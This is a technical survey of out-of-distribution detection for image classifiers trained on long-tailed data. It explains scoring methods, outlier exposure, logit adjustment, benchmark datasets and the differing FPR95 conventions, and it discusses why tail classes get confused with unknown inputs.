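# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs when the training classes are long-tailed

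## Rare classes, unknown inputs and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that belong to none of the classes a trained classifier knows. Inputs that do belong to a known class are in-distribution (ID). Image classifiers need a separate mechanism for OOD detection because their output always names a known class. For example, a network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will classify a photograph of a house number as one of the ten. Long-tailed recognition deals with training sets in which a few head classes have most of the images and many tail classes have only a handful each. Such sets arise when people photograph whatever they come across. iNaturalist 2018, one of the benchmarks in *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* (2023), has 8,142 classes, the largest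 with 1,000 training images and the smallest with 2.

A classifier trained on long-tailed data must recognise images from rare classes and reject unknown inputs, but it tends to have low confidence on both. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) set up the combined problem and most of the benchmarks now used for it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem formally. Inputs come from $X^{in} \cup X^{out}$, and there are $k$ known classes of unequal size. The classifier must name the right class for any $x$ from $X^{in}$, head or tail, and report OOD for any $x$ from $X^{out}$. The real unknown inputs aren't available at training time, so many methods train on auxiliary outliers,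 which are unlabelled images from elsewhere that stand in for them.

In this problem, a tail class is still a known class. Roy and colleagues (2022), working on medical images, instead count all the rare classes as OOD, which Wang and colleagues consider an intrinsically different problem. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2019) addresses a closer problem, open long-tailed recognition. It treats head, tail and "open" classes as one continuous range, with the number of training images falling from thousands to a few and then to zero, and identifies confusion between tail and open classes as a central difficulty. However, it mainly measures classification accuracy over the whole range. When Wang and colleagues tested its method purely as a detector, it beat the simplest baseline but not the methods that train on outliers.

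### A long tail in numbers

Most benchmarks make their long tail artificially, by discarding images from a balanced set. For the CIFAR collections of small colour photographs the rule is exponential. *PI-H2T* (2025), a paper on long-tailed recognition, writes it as $n_i = N\lambda^i$, where $N$ is the original class size and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The imbalance ratio $\rho$ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. The supplement to *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* lists the counts for CIFAR10-LT, the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, at the usual ratio of 100. The classes run in alphabetical order:

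| Class | Training images |
|---|---|
| airplane | 5,000 |
| automobile | 2,997 |
| bird | 1,796 |
| cat | 1,077 |
| deer | 645 |
| dog | 387 |
| frog | 232 |
| horse | 139 |
| ship | 83 |
| truck | 50 |

Each class has about 60% as many images as the one before it. Of the 12,406 images, 40% are airplanes, and the last five classes together make up about 7%. A classifier that labeled every image "airplane" would be right on 40% of images drawn in these proportions, but on only 10% of a test set with equal numbers per class.

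Researchers choose where the tail begins. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* counts the smallest 60% of classes as tail, so deer, with 645 images, is a tail class. On larger datasets, *PI-H2T* counts only classes with 20 images or fewer as tail.

### Scores, thresholds and the standard losses

A detector turns each input into one number, the OOD score, and rejects the input if the number exceeds a threshold. Everything below starts from the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_k(x)$, the raw scores a classifier gives its classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

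$$p_y(x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{f_i(x)}}.$$

**Maximum softmax probability** (MSP) is the oldest of the scores in common use. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed to take the probability of the predicted class as the measure of confidence, which makes the OOD score

$$S_{MSP}(x) = -\max_y p_y(x).$$

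A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, so top probability is a poor guide to confidence in absolute terms. It is still useful for ranking inputs, because unknown inputs tend to get a lower top probability than inputs the network classifies correctly.

**Outlier exposure** (OE) changes the training instead of the score. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the usual classification loss. It pushes the probabilities on auxiliary outliers towards the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$:

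$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{out}}\big[H(\mathcal{U}; p(x))\big], \qquad H(\mathcal{U};p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_i .$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 in their image experiments. With balanced CIFAR-10 as the ID data and the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD images, OE cut the false alarm rate on ID images from 34.9% to 9.5%. They also mention briefly that, with unequal classes, one could train the model's predictions on outliers towards the class prior (each class's share of the data) instead of the uniform distribution. The uniform target worked well enough on their own datasets, and they did not pursue the alternative.

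**Energy** answers a specific complaint about MSP. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so MSP cannot register whether the logits as a group are high or low. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a score that can:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{f_i(x)}.$$

Low energy suggests an ID input and high energy an OOD one. The general formula includes a temperature $T$, and "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" reports that $T=1$ works well and much larger values hurt. Energy is closely related to MSP, since $\log \max_y p_y(x) = E(x) + \max_y f_y(x)$. For ID inputs, the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so the two terms partly cancel in MSP. In the paper's example, an ID photograph and a house number get top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which are too close to tell the two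 apart, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

On balanced CIFAR-10, replacing MSP with energy in the same trained network lowered the share of OOD images accepted as ID from 51.04% to 33.01%, averaged over six test sets. Both scores used a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. On Textures, a set of surface patterns, energy accepted fewer OOD images than MSP at that threshold but ranked ID against OOD images less accurately overall.

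Energy can also shape the training. The same paper fine-tunes the network with a two-sided squared hinge loss, which it adds to the classification loss with weight 0.1:

$$L_{energy} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{in}}\big[\max(0, E(x) - m_{in})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{out}}\big[\max(0, m_{out} - E(x))^2\big].$$

An ID image adds nothing to the loss once its energy is below the margin $m_{in}$, and an auxiliary outlier adds nothing once its energy is above $m_{out}$. With a single hinge on the difference between the two energies, the difference could settle while the energies themselves kept drifting. Fine-tuning with two margins reduced the share of accepted OOD images to 3.32% on CIFAR-10 and 47.55% on CIFAR-100, compared with 8.53% and 58.10% for OE. Each figure comes from a single training run on balanced data.

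Anyone who reimplements this loss has to be careful with the margins. The paper's appendix gives the best values as $m_{in} = -23$ for CIFAR-10 and $-27$ for CIFAR-100, with $m_{out} = -5$ for both. The description of the experiments swaps the search ranges for the two margins, which would let the ID and OOD energies overlap freely. The pytorch-ood library's version of the loss (*Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy*) sets both margins to −1 by default. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* advises choosing margins near the mean energies of the pre-trained model. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, takes a similar approach, deriving both margins from its own classifier's energies on validation data.

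**Logit adjustment** has nothing to do with unknown inputs. It comes from long-tailed recognition, where plain accuracy misleads for the reason the airplane classifier shows. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, aim instead at the balanced error, the average of the error rates of the separate classes. To minimise it, a classifier should pick the class with the highest probability under equal class sizes. By Bayes' rule this probability is proportional to $P(y \mid x)/P(y)$. Dividing by $P(y)$ is the same as subtracting its logarithm from the logit, so the corrected prediction is

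$$\arg\max_y\; f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y ,$$

where $\pi_y$ is the class prior, counted on the training data, and $\tau$ is a tuning constant. $\tau = 1$ follows from the derivation. Other values help in practice because the probabilities of neural networks are often badly calibrated. This version is post-hoc, meaning that it leaves the trained network alone. The same offset can go into the training loss with the opposite sign:

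$$\ell(y, f(x)) = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x) + \tau\log \pi_y}}{\sum_{i} e^{f_i(x) + \tau \log \pi_i}} .$$

The model then predicts from its plain logits. On CIFAR10-LT with $\tau = 1$, this loss adds a margin of $\log(5000/50) \approx 4.6$ between the truck and airplane logits for truck images.

The following example combines these ideas, using invented logits. Classes A, B and C have 900, 90 and 10 training images, so their priors are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Of two test images, one belongs to C and the other belongs to none of the three classes.

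| | Image of tail class C | Unknown image |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (A, B, C) | 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.0, −1.5, −1.0 |
| Softmax probabilities | 0.63, 0.14, 0.23 | 0.63, 0.14, 0.23 |
| Energy | −2.46 | −0.46 |
| Logits after adjustment, $\tau=1$ | 2.11, 2.91, 5.61 | 0.11, 0.91, 3.61 |
| Predicted class, before and after | A, then C | A, then C |

Each of the unknown image's logits is 2 lower than the tail image's, so MSP gives both images the same score and cannot separate them, but energy can. If the unknown image were used as an auxiliary outlier, its OE term would be 1.30, and training would push it towards the minimum of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, where all three probabilities are equal. Under the hinge loss with margins of −3 and −1, the tail image would have a loss of $(−2.46 + 3)^2 \approx 0.29$ and the unknown image a loss of 0.

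Logit adjustment corrects the label of the tail image from A to C, but it also relabels the unknown image as C, with an adjusted probability of 91% in both cases. A method that raises a classifier's confidence in rare classes can therefore also raise its confidence on inputs it should reject.

### The test beds

Nearly all the work on this problem uses the same three ID datasets, CIFAR10-LT, CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT. At ratio 100, CIFAR100-LT has 500 images in its largest class and 5 in its smallest, and 30 of its 100 classes have fewer than 20 images. Each CIFAR dataset keeps its original test set of 10,000 images, divided equally among the classes. ImageNet-LT, which Liu, Miao and colleagues built for their open-world task, has about 115,800 training images in 1,000 classes. Its class sizes follow a Pareto distribution from 1,280 down to 5, a ratio of 256. The usual networks are ResNet18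 for the CIFAR sets and ResNet50 for ImageNet-LT.

Earlier benchmarks treated one dataset as ID and every other dataset as OOD. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) pointed out that about 15% of the test images in Tiny ImageNet show things that belong to CIFAR-10 classes. Golden retrievers and Chihuahuas, for example, belong to CIFAR-10's dog class. A detector that rejects these images is responding to which dataset they came from rather than what they show. Yang, Wang and colleagues moved whole matching classes to the ID side, then checked the remaining images by hand for any that contained a known object.

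Published detectors made far more errors as a result. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and Tiny ImageNet as OOD data, the energy score's error rate (FPR95) rose from 1.56% to 50.6%. For MCD, a method that trains two disagreeing classifiers on outliers, it rose from 0.01% to 68.6%.

The resulting benchmark, SC-OOD, supplies six test sets for the CIFAR experiments: Textures, SVHN (house numbers), LSUN, Places365 (scenes), Tiny ImageNet, and whichever of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is not the ID dataset. Papers usually report the mean over the six, but results vary widely between them. When Wang and colleagues trained with OE on CIFAR10-LT and set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD images, the detector wrongly rejected 16% of ID images with SVHN as the unknown and 57% with CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is harder because it has classes similar to those in CIFAR-10, such as pickup trucks, which resemble CIFAR-10's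 automobiles and trucks.

ImageNet-LT has a single OOD test set, ImageNet-1k-OOD, which Wang and colleagues assembled from ImageNet-22k. It contains 50,000 images, 50 from each of 1,000 randomly chosen classes. None of these classes appears among the ID classes or the auxiliary outliers.

### Accuracy, AUROC and AUPR

Accuracy (ACC) is the share of ID test images that the model assigns to the right class when no images are rejected. Because the test sets are balanced, ACC equals one minus the balanced error, and a tail class counts as much as a head class. The average can still hide low accuracy on tail classes. In the experiments of Miao and colleagues, a model trained with OE on ImageNet-LT reached 44.00% over all classes and 7.65% on the tail classes.

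Some tables also give ACC95, the accuracy on the ID images that remain after the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images. ACC95 can rise when the detector gets worse. For the OE model on CIFAR10-LT, it was 81% with SVHN as the OOD data and 95% with CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100, the detector had rejected more than half of the ID images, presumably including most of the difficult ones.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures detection without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the AUROC stays the same if the two groups swap roles and the sign of the score is flipped.

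The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), by contrast, depends on which group is treated as the positive class. Precision is the share of positives among the inputs the detector flags, recall is the share of all positives that it flags, and the area summarises the trade-off. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports both AUPR-In, with ID images as positives, and AUPR-Out, with OOD images as positives. Miao and colleagues call these AP-in and AP-out. Wang and colleagues report a single AUPR, which must be the OOD version because their method's 89.24% on CIFAR10-LT appears as AP-out in Miao and colleagues' later paper.

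AUPR also depends on how many ID and OOD images the test contains. A detector that guesses at random scores roughly the share of positives, which is 50% only if the two groups are equal in size. This seems to matter on ImageNet-LT, where plain MSP is barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues report an AUPR of 51.63% for MSP, as one would expect with 50,000 ID and 50,000 OOD images. Miao and colleagues report 35.60% for AP-in and 74.18% for AP-out, which would fit a test with more than twice as many OOD images as ID images. Perhaps their ID images were the 20,000-image validation set that comes with ImageNet-LT. If so, the AUPR columns of the two papers are not comparable on this dataset, though AUROC would be largely unaffected.

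### Two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and its meaning depends on whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs are treated as the positive class.

Wang and colleagues follow Hendrycks and colleagues in treating OOD inputs as positives. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs it wrongly rejects. Miao and colleagues follow the energy paper in treating ID inputs as positives. They set the threshold so that the detector keeps 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts. Lower is better under both definitions and a perfect detector scores zero, but an imperfect detector can get very different scores under the two.

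Suppose a test has 20 ID images and 20 OOD images, with these OOD scores:

| OOD score | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 or less | 14 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 10 |

In this example, the 14 low-scoring ID images represent head classes and the other six represent tail classes. To catch 19 of the 20 OOD images, the detector must reject every image scoring 0.40 or higher. This also rejects five ID images, so FPR95 as Wang and colleagues define it is 5/20, or 25%. To keep 19 of the 20 ID images, the detector may reject only images scoring above 0.75. Ten OOD images are then accepted, so FPR95 as Miao and colleagues define it is 10/20, or 50%. Both calculations use the same scores, which give an AUROC of 89.5%.

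A gap of this size also occurs with real detectors. For OE on CIFAR10-LT, the two papers report nearly identical AUROCs (89.77% and 89.76%) but very different FPR95 values (34.65% and 53.19%). A table that mixes the conventions can therefore reverse the ranking of two detectors.

Both conventions are valid, but they suit different questions. Setting the threshold to keep 95% of ID inputs requires only ID data, which whoever deploys the model has. Setting it to catch 95% of OOD inputs requires a sample of the unknown inputs, which nobody has in practice, but it shows directly what share of ID images is rejected at a given level of protection. With a long tail, a detector that keeps 95% of ID inputs overall can still reject much of a single class. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, so a detector on CIFAR10-LT could reject 500 trucks, half of the class, and no other ID image,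 and still keep 95%.

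## Why detectors get worse when training classes are unequal in size

Detectors that work well after balanced training become much less reliable when the training classes are unequal in size. Wang and colleagues measured this drop by training six existing detectors twice with a ResNet18, once on balanced CIFAR-10 and once on CIFAR10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100. They averaged the results over the six SC-OOD test sets. In their benchmark, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly rejected.

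Of the six methods, only MSP trains without auxiliary outliers. EnergyOE uses the energy loss with two margins. OECC replaces the OE penalty and adds a term for confidence calibration. NTOM assigns all outliers to one extra class and selects the most informative ones in each epoch, while SOFL spreads outliers over several extra classes.

| Detector | AUROC, balanced → long-tailed | FPR95 | Accuracy |
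|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.86 → 72.28 | 52.52 → 66.07 | 93.45 → 72.34 |
| OE | 96.68 → 89.92 | 14.59 → 34.80 | 92.81 → 73.30 |
| EnergyOE | 96.59 → 89.31 | 14.80 → 40.88 | 93.07 → 74.68 |
| SOFL | 96.74 → 91.13 | 14.57 → 34.98 | 89.13 → 54.42 |
| OECC | 96.27 → 87.28 | 14.77 → 45.24 | 91.95 → 60.16 |
| NTOM | 96.92 → 92.89 | 14.95 → 29.03 | 91.44 → 66.41 |

With balanced training, the five detectors that use outliers perform almost equally well, with FPR95 between 14.57% and 14.95%. With long-tailed training, their FPR95 ranges from 29.03% to 45.24%, so the balanced results don't show which detector will perform best with a long tail.

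The long-tailed ranking is less certain because each figure appears to come from one training run. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* has newer CIFAR10-LT results for five of the six detectors, all but OECC. NTOM's FPR95 is 36.53% there instead of 29.03%, which puts it behind OE (32.81%) and SOFL (33.67%). SOFL's accuracy is 70.59% instead of 54.42%. Overall detection performance is similar in both papers, and every detector trained on outliers still has an FPR95 more than twice as high as the balanced results in the 2022 benchmark.

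CIFAR10-LT is smaller than CIFAR-10 as well as imbalanced, with 12,406 images instead of 50,000, so some of the damage could come from having less data. A balanced set of 12,406 images would separate the two effects, but the benchmark doesn't include one. Wang and colleagues also ran OE at an imbalance ratio of 50, which offers a rough check. By the exponential rule, that training set has about 14,000 images, only 13% more than at ratio 100, yet FPR95 fell from 34.65% to 24.73% and accuracy rose from 73.84% to 83.34%. Such a large change from so few extra images suggests that their distribution over the classes matters a great deal.

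### Adding long-tailed recognition to outlier exposure

An obvious remedy is to combine OE with an existing long-tailed recognition method for raising accuracy on rare classes. Wang and colleagues tried this with logit adjustment, re-weighting and τ-normalisation. Re-weighting makes errors on rare classes count more in the training loss, and τ-normalisation rescales the last-layer weights of each class, which tend to be larger for head classes.

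| Added to OE | CIFAR10-LT: AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy | CIFAR100-LT: AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.92 | 34.80 | 73.30 | 72.62 | 68.69 | 39.33 |
| Re-weighting | 89.34 | 37.09 | 70.35 | 72.07 | 70.62 | 39.42 |
| τ-normalisation | 89.58 | 33.80 | 73.33 | 72.71 | 68.04 | 40.87 |
| Logit adjustment | 89.46 | 34.94 | 73.93 | 72.56 | 68.24 | 42.06 |

None of these methods restores detection to the level of balanced training, where FPR95 on CIFAR10 is 14.59%. The best FPR95 on CIFAR10-LT is 33.80%. Most of the differences in detection are also small compared with the variation between runs. Over six runs of OE alone, the standard deviation of FPR95 was 0.46 points on CIFAR10-LT and 1.07 on CIFAR100-LT. The exception is re-weighting, which made FPR95 worse on both datasets. Logit adjustment raised accuracy on CIFAR100-LT by 2.73 points but had no clear effect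 on detection.

Shin and Chung (2024), in *Representation Norm Amplification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tail Learning*, examined more closely why logit adjustment and OE combine badly. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR10-LT with each method alone, with both and with neither, and used SVHN as the OOD data. FPR95 is again the share of ID images wrongly rejected. "Rare" means the third of the classes with the fewest training images.

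| Training | Accuracy: all ID | Rare | FPR95: all ID | Rare | Mean confidence: OOD | Rare | All ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.65 | 51.32 | 61.49 | 80.17 | 87.03 | 90.16 | 93.51 |
| Logit adjustment | 77.30 | 64.18 | 52.64 | 66.04 | 81.65 | 89.54 | 92.75 |
| OE | 74.85 | 57.60 | 15.74 | 25.64 | 10.91 | 46.64 | 65.04 |
| Both | 75.32 | 57.93 | 17.92 | 28.45 | 10.94 | 46.63 | 64.01 |

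Logit adjustment raises accuracy on the rare classes by almost 13 points when the model is trained without outliers, but by only 0.33 points when it is trained with outlier exposure (OE). OE alone still beats plain cross-entropy on those classes by about six points.

Shin and Chung attribute this to conflicting demands on the logits. Logit adjustment asks for a wide margin between tail and head logits on rare images, while OE asks for equal logits on outliers. They also work out how outliers affect the last layer. Let $h(x)$ be the features that enter this layer and $w_c$ the weights of class $c$, so that $f_c(x) = w_c^\top h(x)$. For a batch of $B$ training images $x_i$ and $B$ outliers $x'_i$, with the features held fixed, the gradient of the OE loss is

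$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} h(x_i)\big(p_c(x_i) - \mathbb{1}[y_i = c]\big) + \frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} h(x'_i)\big(p_c(x'_i) - \tfrac{1}{k}\big).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[y_i=c]$ is 1 for images of class $c$ and 0 for all others, so only images of class $c$ pull $w_c$ towards the features of that class, whereas every outlier acts on the weights of every class. A random batch of 256 images from CIFAR10-LT contains about 103 airplanes and one truck. If the training step also uses 256 outliers, all of them act on the truck weights, but only one image pulls those weights towards truck features. Whenever an outlier's truck probability is below $1/k$, the step moves the truck weights towards that outlier's features. This raises the truck logit on images that resemble the outlier, which makes trucks harder to tell from unknown inputs.

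The three methods failed when combined with OE, but they may work with other ways of using outliers. When Miao and colleagues added the same methods to a classifier with an extra class for outliers, AUROC rose in every case.

### Rejected tail images and accepted unknowns

To explain the drop in detection performance, Wang and colleagues trained networks with OE on CIFAR10-LT and on balanced data, then plotted the networks' features for 100 test images from each class and 100 OOD images. After training on CIFAR10-LT, the OOD images overlapped heavily with tail classes such as horse and ship but stayed well apart from airplane, automobile and bird. After balanced training, the OOD images stayed apart from every class. They concluded that the model has few tail images to train on, so it gives them low confidence and confuses them with unknown inputs. They called this a likely major cause of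 the drop and designed a method that separates only the tail classes from outliers.

Shin and Chung's per-class figures fit this explanation. Even with SVHN, one of the easier OOD sets, the OE detector wrongly rejects 26% of images from the rare classes, compared with 16% of ID images overall. With plain cross-entropy training, the figure for rare classes is 80%.

Miao and colleagues measured the difference across all six OOD test sets. They tested the detector once with only tail images and OOD images, and once with only head images and OOD images. Their FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted. The results for OE were:

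| ID dataset | AUROC: tail against OOD | Head against OOD | FPR95: tail against OOD | Head against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 82.60 | 95.97 | 72.10 | 20.57 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 64.08 | 84.42 | 92.48 | 70.17 |

On CIFAR10-LT, the AUROC for head classes is close to the 96.68% that OE reached over all classes after balanced training. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from two papers and some classes are easier than others, but it suggests that tail images account for most of the AUROC lost on this dataset. On CIFAR100-LT, however, a detector that keeps 95% of the head images also accepts 70% of the OOD images, so having many training images (up to 500 per class) doesn't make a class easy to separate from OOD inputs.

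Detectors also mistake OOD images for members of head classes. Miao and colleagues found that on CIFAR100-LT, a model with an outlier class was most confident about OOD images when it assigned them to head classes. The AUROCs in the table can't isolate this error, because the head-class and tail-class AUROCs are computed with the same OOD images. An OOD image that the model confidently takes for an airplane gets a low OOD score, which lowers both AUROCs.

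In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested OE, an energy-based detector and the method of Wang and colleagues on CIFAR10-LT. They set the threshold so that each detector caught 95% of OOD images, then sorted the wrongly rejected ID images by true class and the wrongly accepted OOD images by predicted class. With all three methods, the rejected ID images came disproportionately from tail classes, and the accepted OOD images mostly received head-class labels.

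This bias toward head classes appeared only on the OOD images that the detectors missed. On the images they caught, OE's average probability for the predicted class was between 0.11 and 0.16 for all ten classes, close to the 0.10 of a uniform prediction.

Unequal class sizes can make a detector mistake unfamiliar images for known ones and known images from small classes for unfamiliar ones. If 40% of the training images are airplanes, the classifier tends to label an unclear image "airplane", and the high probability of that label makes the image look known. If only 0.4% are trucks, the classifier needs much stronger evidence to give "truck" a high probability, so a real truck can look unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues describe this as large (head) classes taking up too much of the feature space and small (tail) classes too little, and they derive a class-dependent bias that accounts for both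 errors.

The counts from Liu and colleagues correct the first explanation, but they don't show that the two errors do equal damage. The threshold fixes the number of accepted OOD images at 5% of the 50,000 in ImageNet-1k-OOD, or 2,500. A better detector rejects fewer ID images at this threshold, but it still accepts 2,500 OOD images, and only their predicted classes can change. Liu and colleagues report that their method assigns fewer of these images to head classes, so it must assign more to other classes.

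The counts show that confusion between tail classes and unknowns is only part of the problem, so a method that only separates outliers from tail classes may still accept too many outliers as head classes. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* treats both errors as established. Poor performance on tail classes is still a problem for existing detectors, and *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a reason for its new method.

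### Does a better classifier detect better?

Every detector in the 2022 benchmark lost classification accuracy as well as detection performance, so improving classification might also improve detection. The best-known support for this idea is in *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021). Open-set recognition is similar to OOD detection but concerns only new kinds of object, not other changes such as image style. Vaze and colleagues trained three methods on standard small benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC against unknown ones. On ImageNet, across several architectures, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar classes. Within the ResNet family it was almost 1.

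They explain the correlation through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if it's right on 70% of the images to which it gives 70% confidence, and so on for every other confidence level. With unlimited data, the usual classification loss leads to perfect calibration. A model with lower test error should be closer to perfect calibration, so its low confidence should be a better sign that an image belongs to no known class.

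The argument is weaker with a long tail. Calibration on the training distribution depends mostly on head classes, so a model could be well calibrated on average and still be underconfident on nearly every image from a tail class such as trucks. Calibration also concerns only images from known classes, so extending it to images from unknown classes is an assumption even with balanced data.

Wei, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *EAT*, tested the idea on CIFAR100-LT with two classifiers designed for long-tailed data. RIDE combines several expert classifiers, and GLMC trains on mixtures of images. Wei and colleagues also combined each with their own detection method, EAT, which trains on outliers. FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected.

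| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 48.49 | 66.18 | 77.73 |
| GLMC | 54.51 | 65.01 | 79.65 |
| RIDE + EAT | 47.94 | 72.41 | 71.99 |
| GLMC + EAT | 52.30 | 73.07 | 69.31 |

GLMC is six points more accurate than RIDE at classification but slightly worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that a classifier with high accuracy is automatically a good detector. It is evidence that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection, but Vaze and colleagues reported a correlation, which allows for exceptions. Two models are too few to test whether a correlation exists, since a line can be drawn through any two points.

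The difference in AUROC is also only 1.17 points, and OE's AUROC on the same dataset had a standard deviation of 0.68 over six runs. It is therefore safer to conclude that GLMC detects no better than RIDE than that it detects worse. With EAT added, the order reverses and the better classifier has the higher AUROC. The effect of EAT itself is clearer. It raised AUROC by 6 and 8 points while accuracy fell by 0.55 and 2.21, so detection can improve considerably even when classification does not.

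GLMC's weak detection might also have little to do with the long tail. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ordinary ImageNet, using 21 post-hoc detectors. Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to the standard model's 76.19% (a rank correlation of 0.38), but above that the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). MixUp, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, were among the training recipes that hurt detection, and GLMC uses both.

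*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) also found a weaker correlation between accuracy and AUROC among accurate models. The correlation was 0.6 to 0.73 across all models at most difficulty levels, but 0.34 to 0.43 among the most accurate fifth.

Long-tailed classifiers are far from that level of accuracy, and better classification may still improve their detection. In Shin and Chung's experiment, switching from cross-entropy to logit adjustment raised accuracy from 72.65% to 77.30% and cut FPR95 from 61.49% to 52.64%, without training on outliers. Training on outliers improved detection much more. The OE model's FPR95 was 15.74%, although its accuracy, 74.85%, was lower than the logit-adjusted model's.

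## Contrastive training with separate branches for detection and classification

Outlier exposure (OE) trains a network's output probabilities. Contrastive learning trains the features from which the network computes those probabilities, so it can directly reduce the overlap between tail classes and unknown inputs. In 2022 Wang and colleagues added a contrastive loss to OE and called the method PASCL (partial and asymmetric supervised contrastive learning). They also gave the network a second set of normalisation and output layers, so that classification and detection use different outputs.

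### Pulling and pushing features

Supervised contrastive learning compares images in pairs. A small extra network turns the features of each image $x$ into a vector $z(x)$, usually of length 1, so the dot product of two vectors measures how similar they are. One image serves as the anchor. The loss is low when the anchor is similar to other images of its class (the positives) and dissimilar to the rest:

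$$L_c(x) = -\frac{1}{|P(x)|}\sum_{p \in P(x)} \log \frac{\exp(z(x)^\top z(p)/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(x)} \exp(z(x)^\top z(a)/\tau)}.$$

$P(x)$ is the set of positives, and $A(x)$ is the set of all images the loss compares with the anchor, including the positives. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the images most similar to the anchor. PASCL keeps this formula but changes which images are included in it.

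| | Ordinary version, with outliers as one more class | PASCL |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | All ID images and outliers | Tail-class images |
| Contrasts, $A(x)$ | All other images | Other tail-class images and outliers |
| Images the loss pulls together | Each ID class, and all outliers | Each tail class |

"Partial" means that the loss leaves out head-class images. Head images and outliers make up most of the training data and already lie fairly far apart, so Wang and colleagues expected this easy distinction to dominate training at the expense of the harder one between tail images and outliers. "Asymmetric" means that outliers serve as contrasts but never as anchors. If an outlier were an anchor, the other outliers would be its positives, and the loss would pull together images that have nothing in common except belonging to no ID class.

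Take an invented batch of two trucks, one ship, two airplanes and two outliers (a street sign and a plate of food). With the first truck as the anchor and $\tau = 0.1$, the sum in the denominator could look like this:

| Contrast | Similarity $s$ to the anchor | $e^{s/0.1}$ | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second truck (the positive) | 0.6 | 403.4 | 70.2% |
| Street sign | 0.5 | 148.4 | 25.8% |
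| Ship | 0.3 | 20.1 | 3.5% |
| Plate of food | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.5% |

The loss is $-\log 0.702 \approx 0.35$. Its gradient pushes each non-truck away in proportion to its share, so the street sign gets 87% of the push and the ship 12%. The loss excludes the airplanes. If it included them, with a similarity of 0.4 each, the street sign's part of the push would fall to 53%. The second truck is an anchor in the same way. The batch contains no other ship, so the ship can only be a contrast. The street sign and the plate of food are never anchors, and no term pulls them towards each other.

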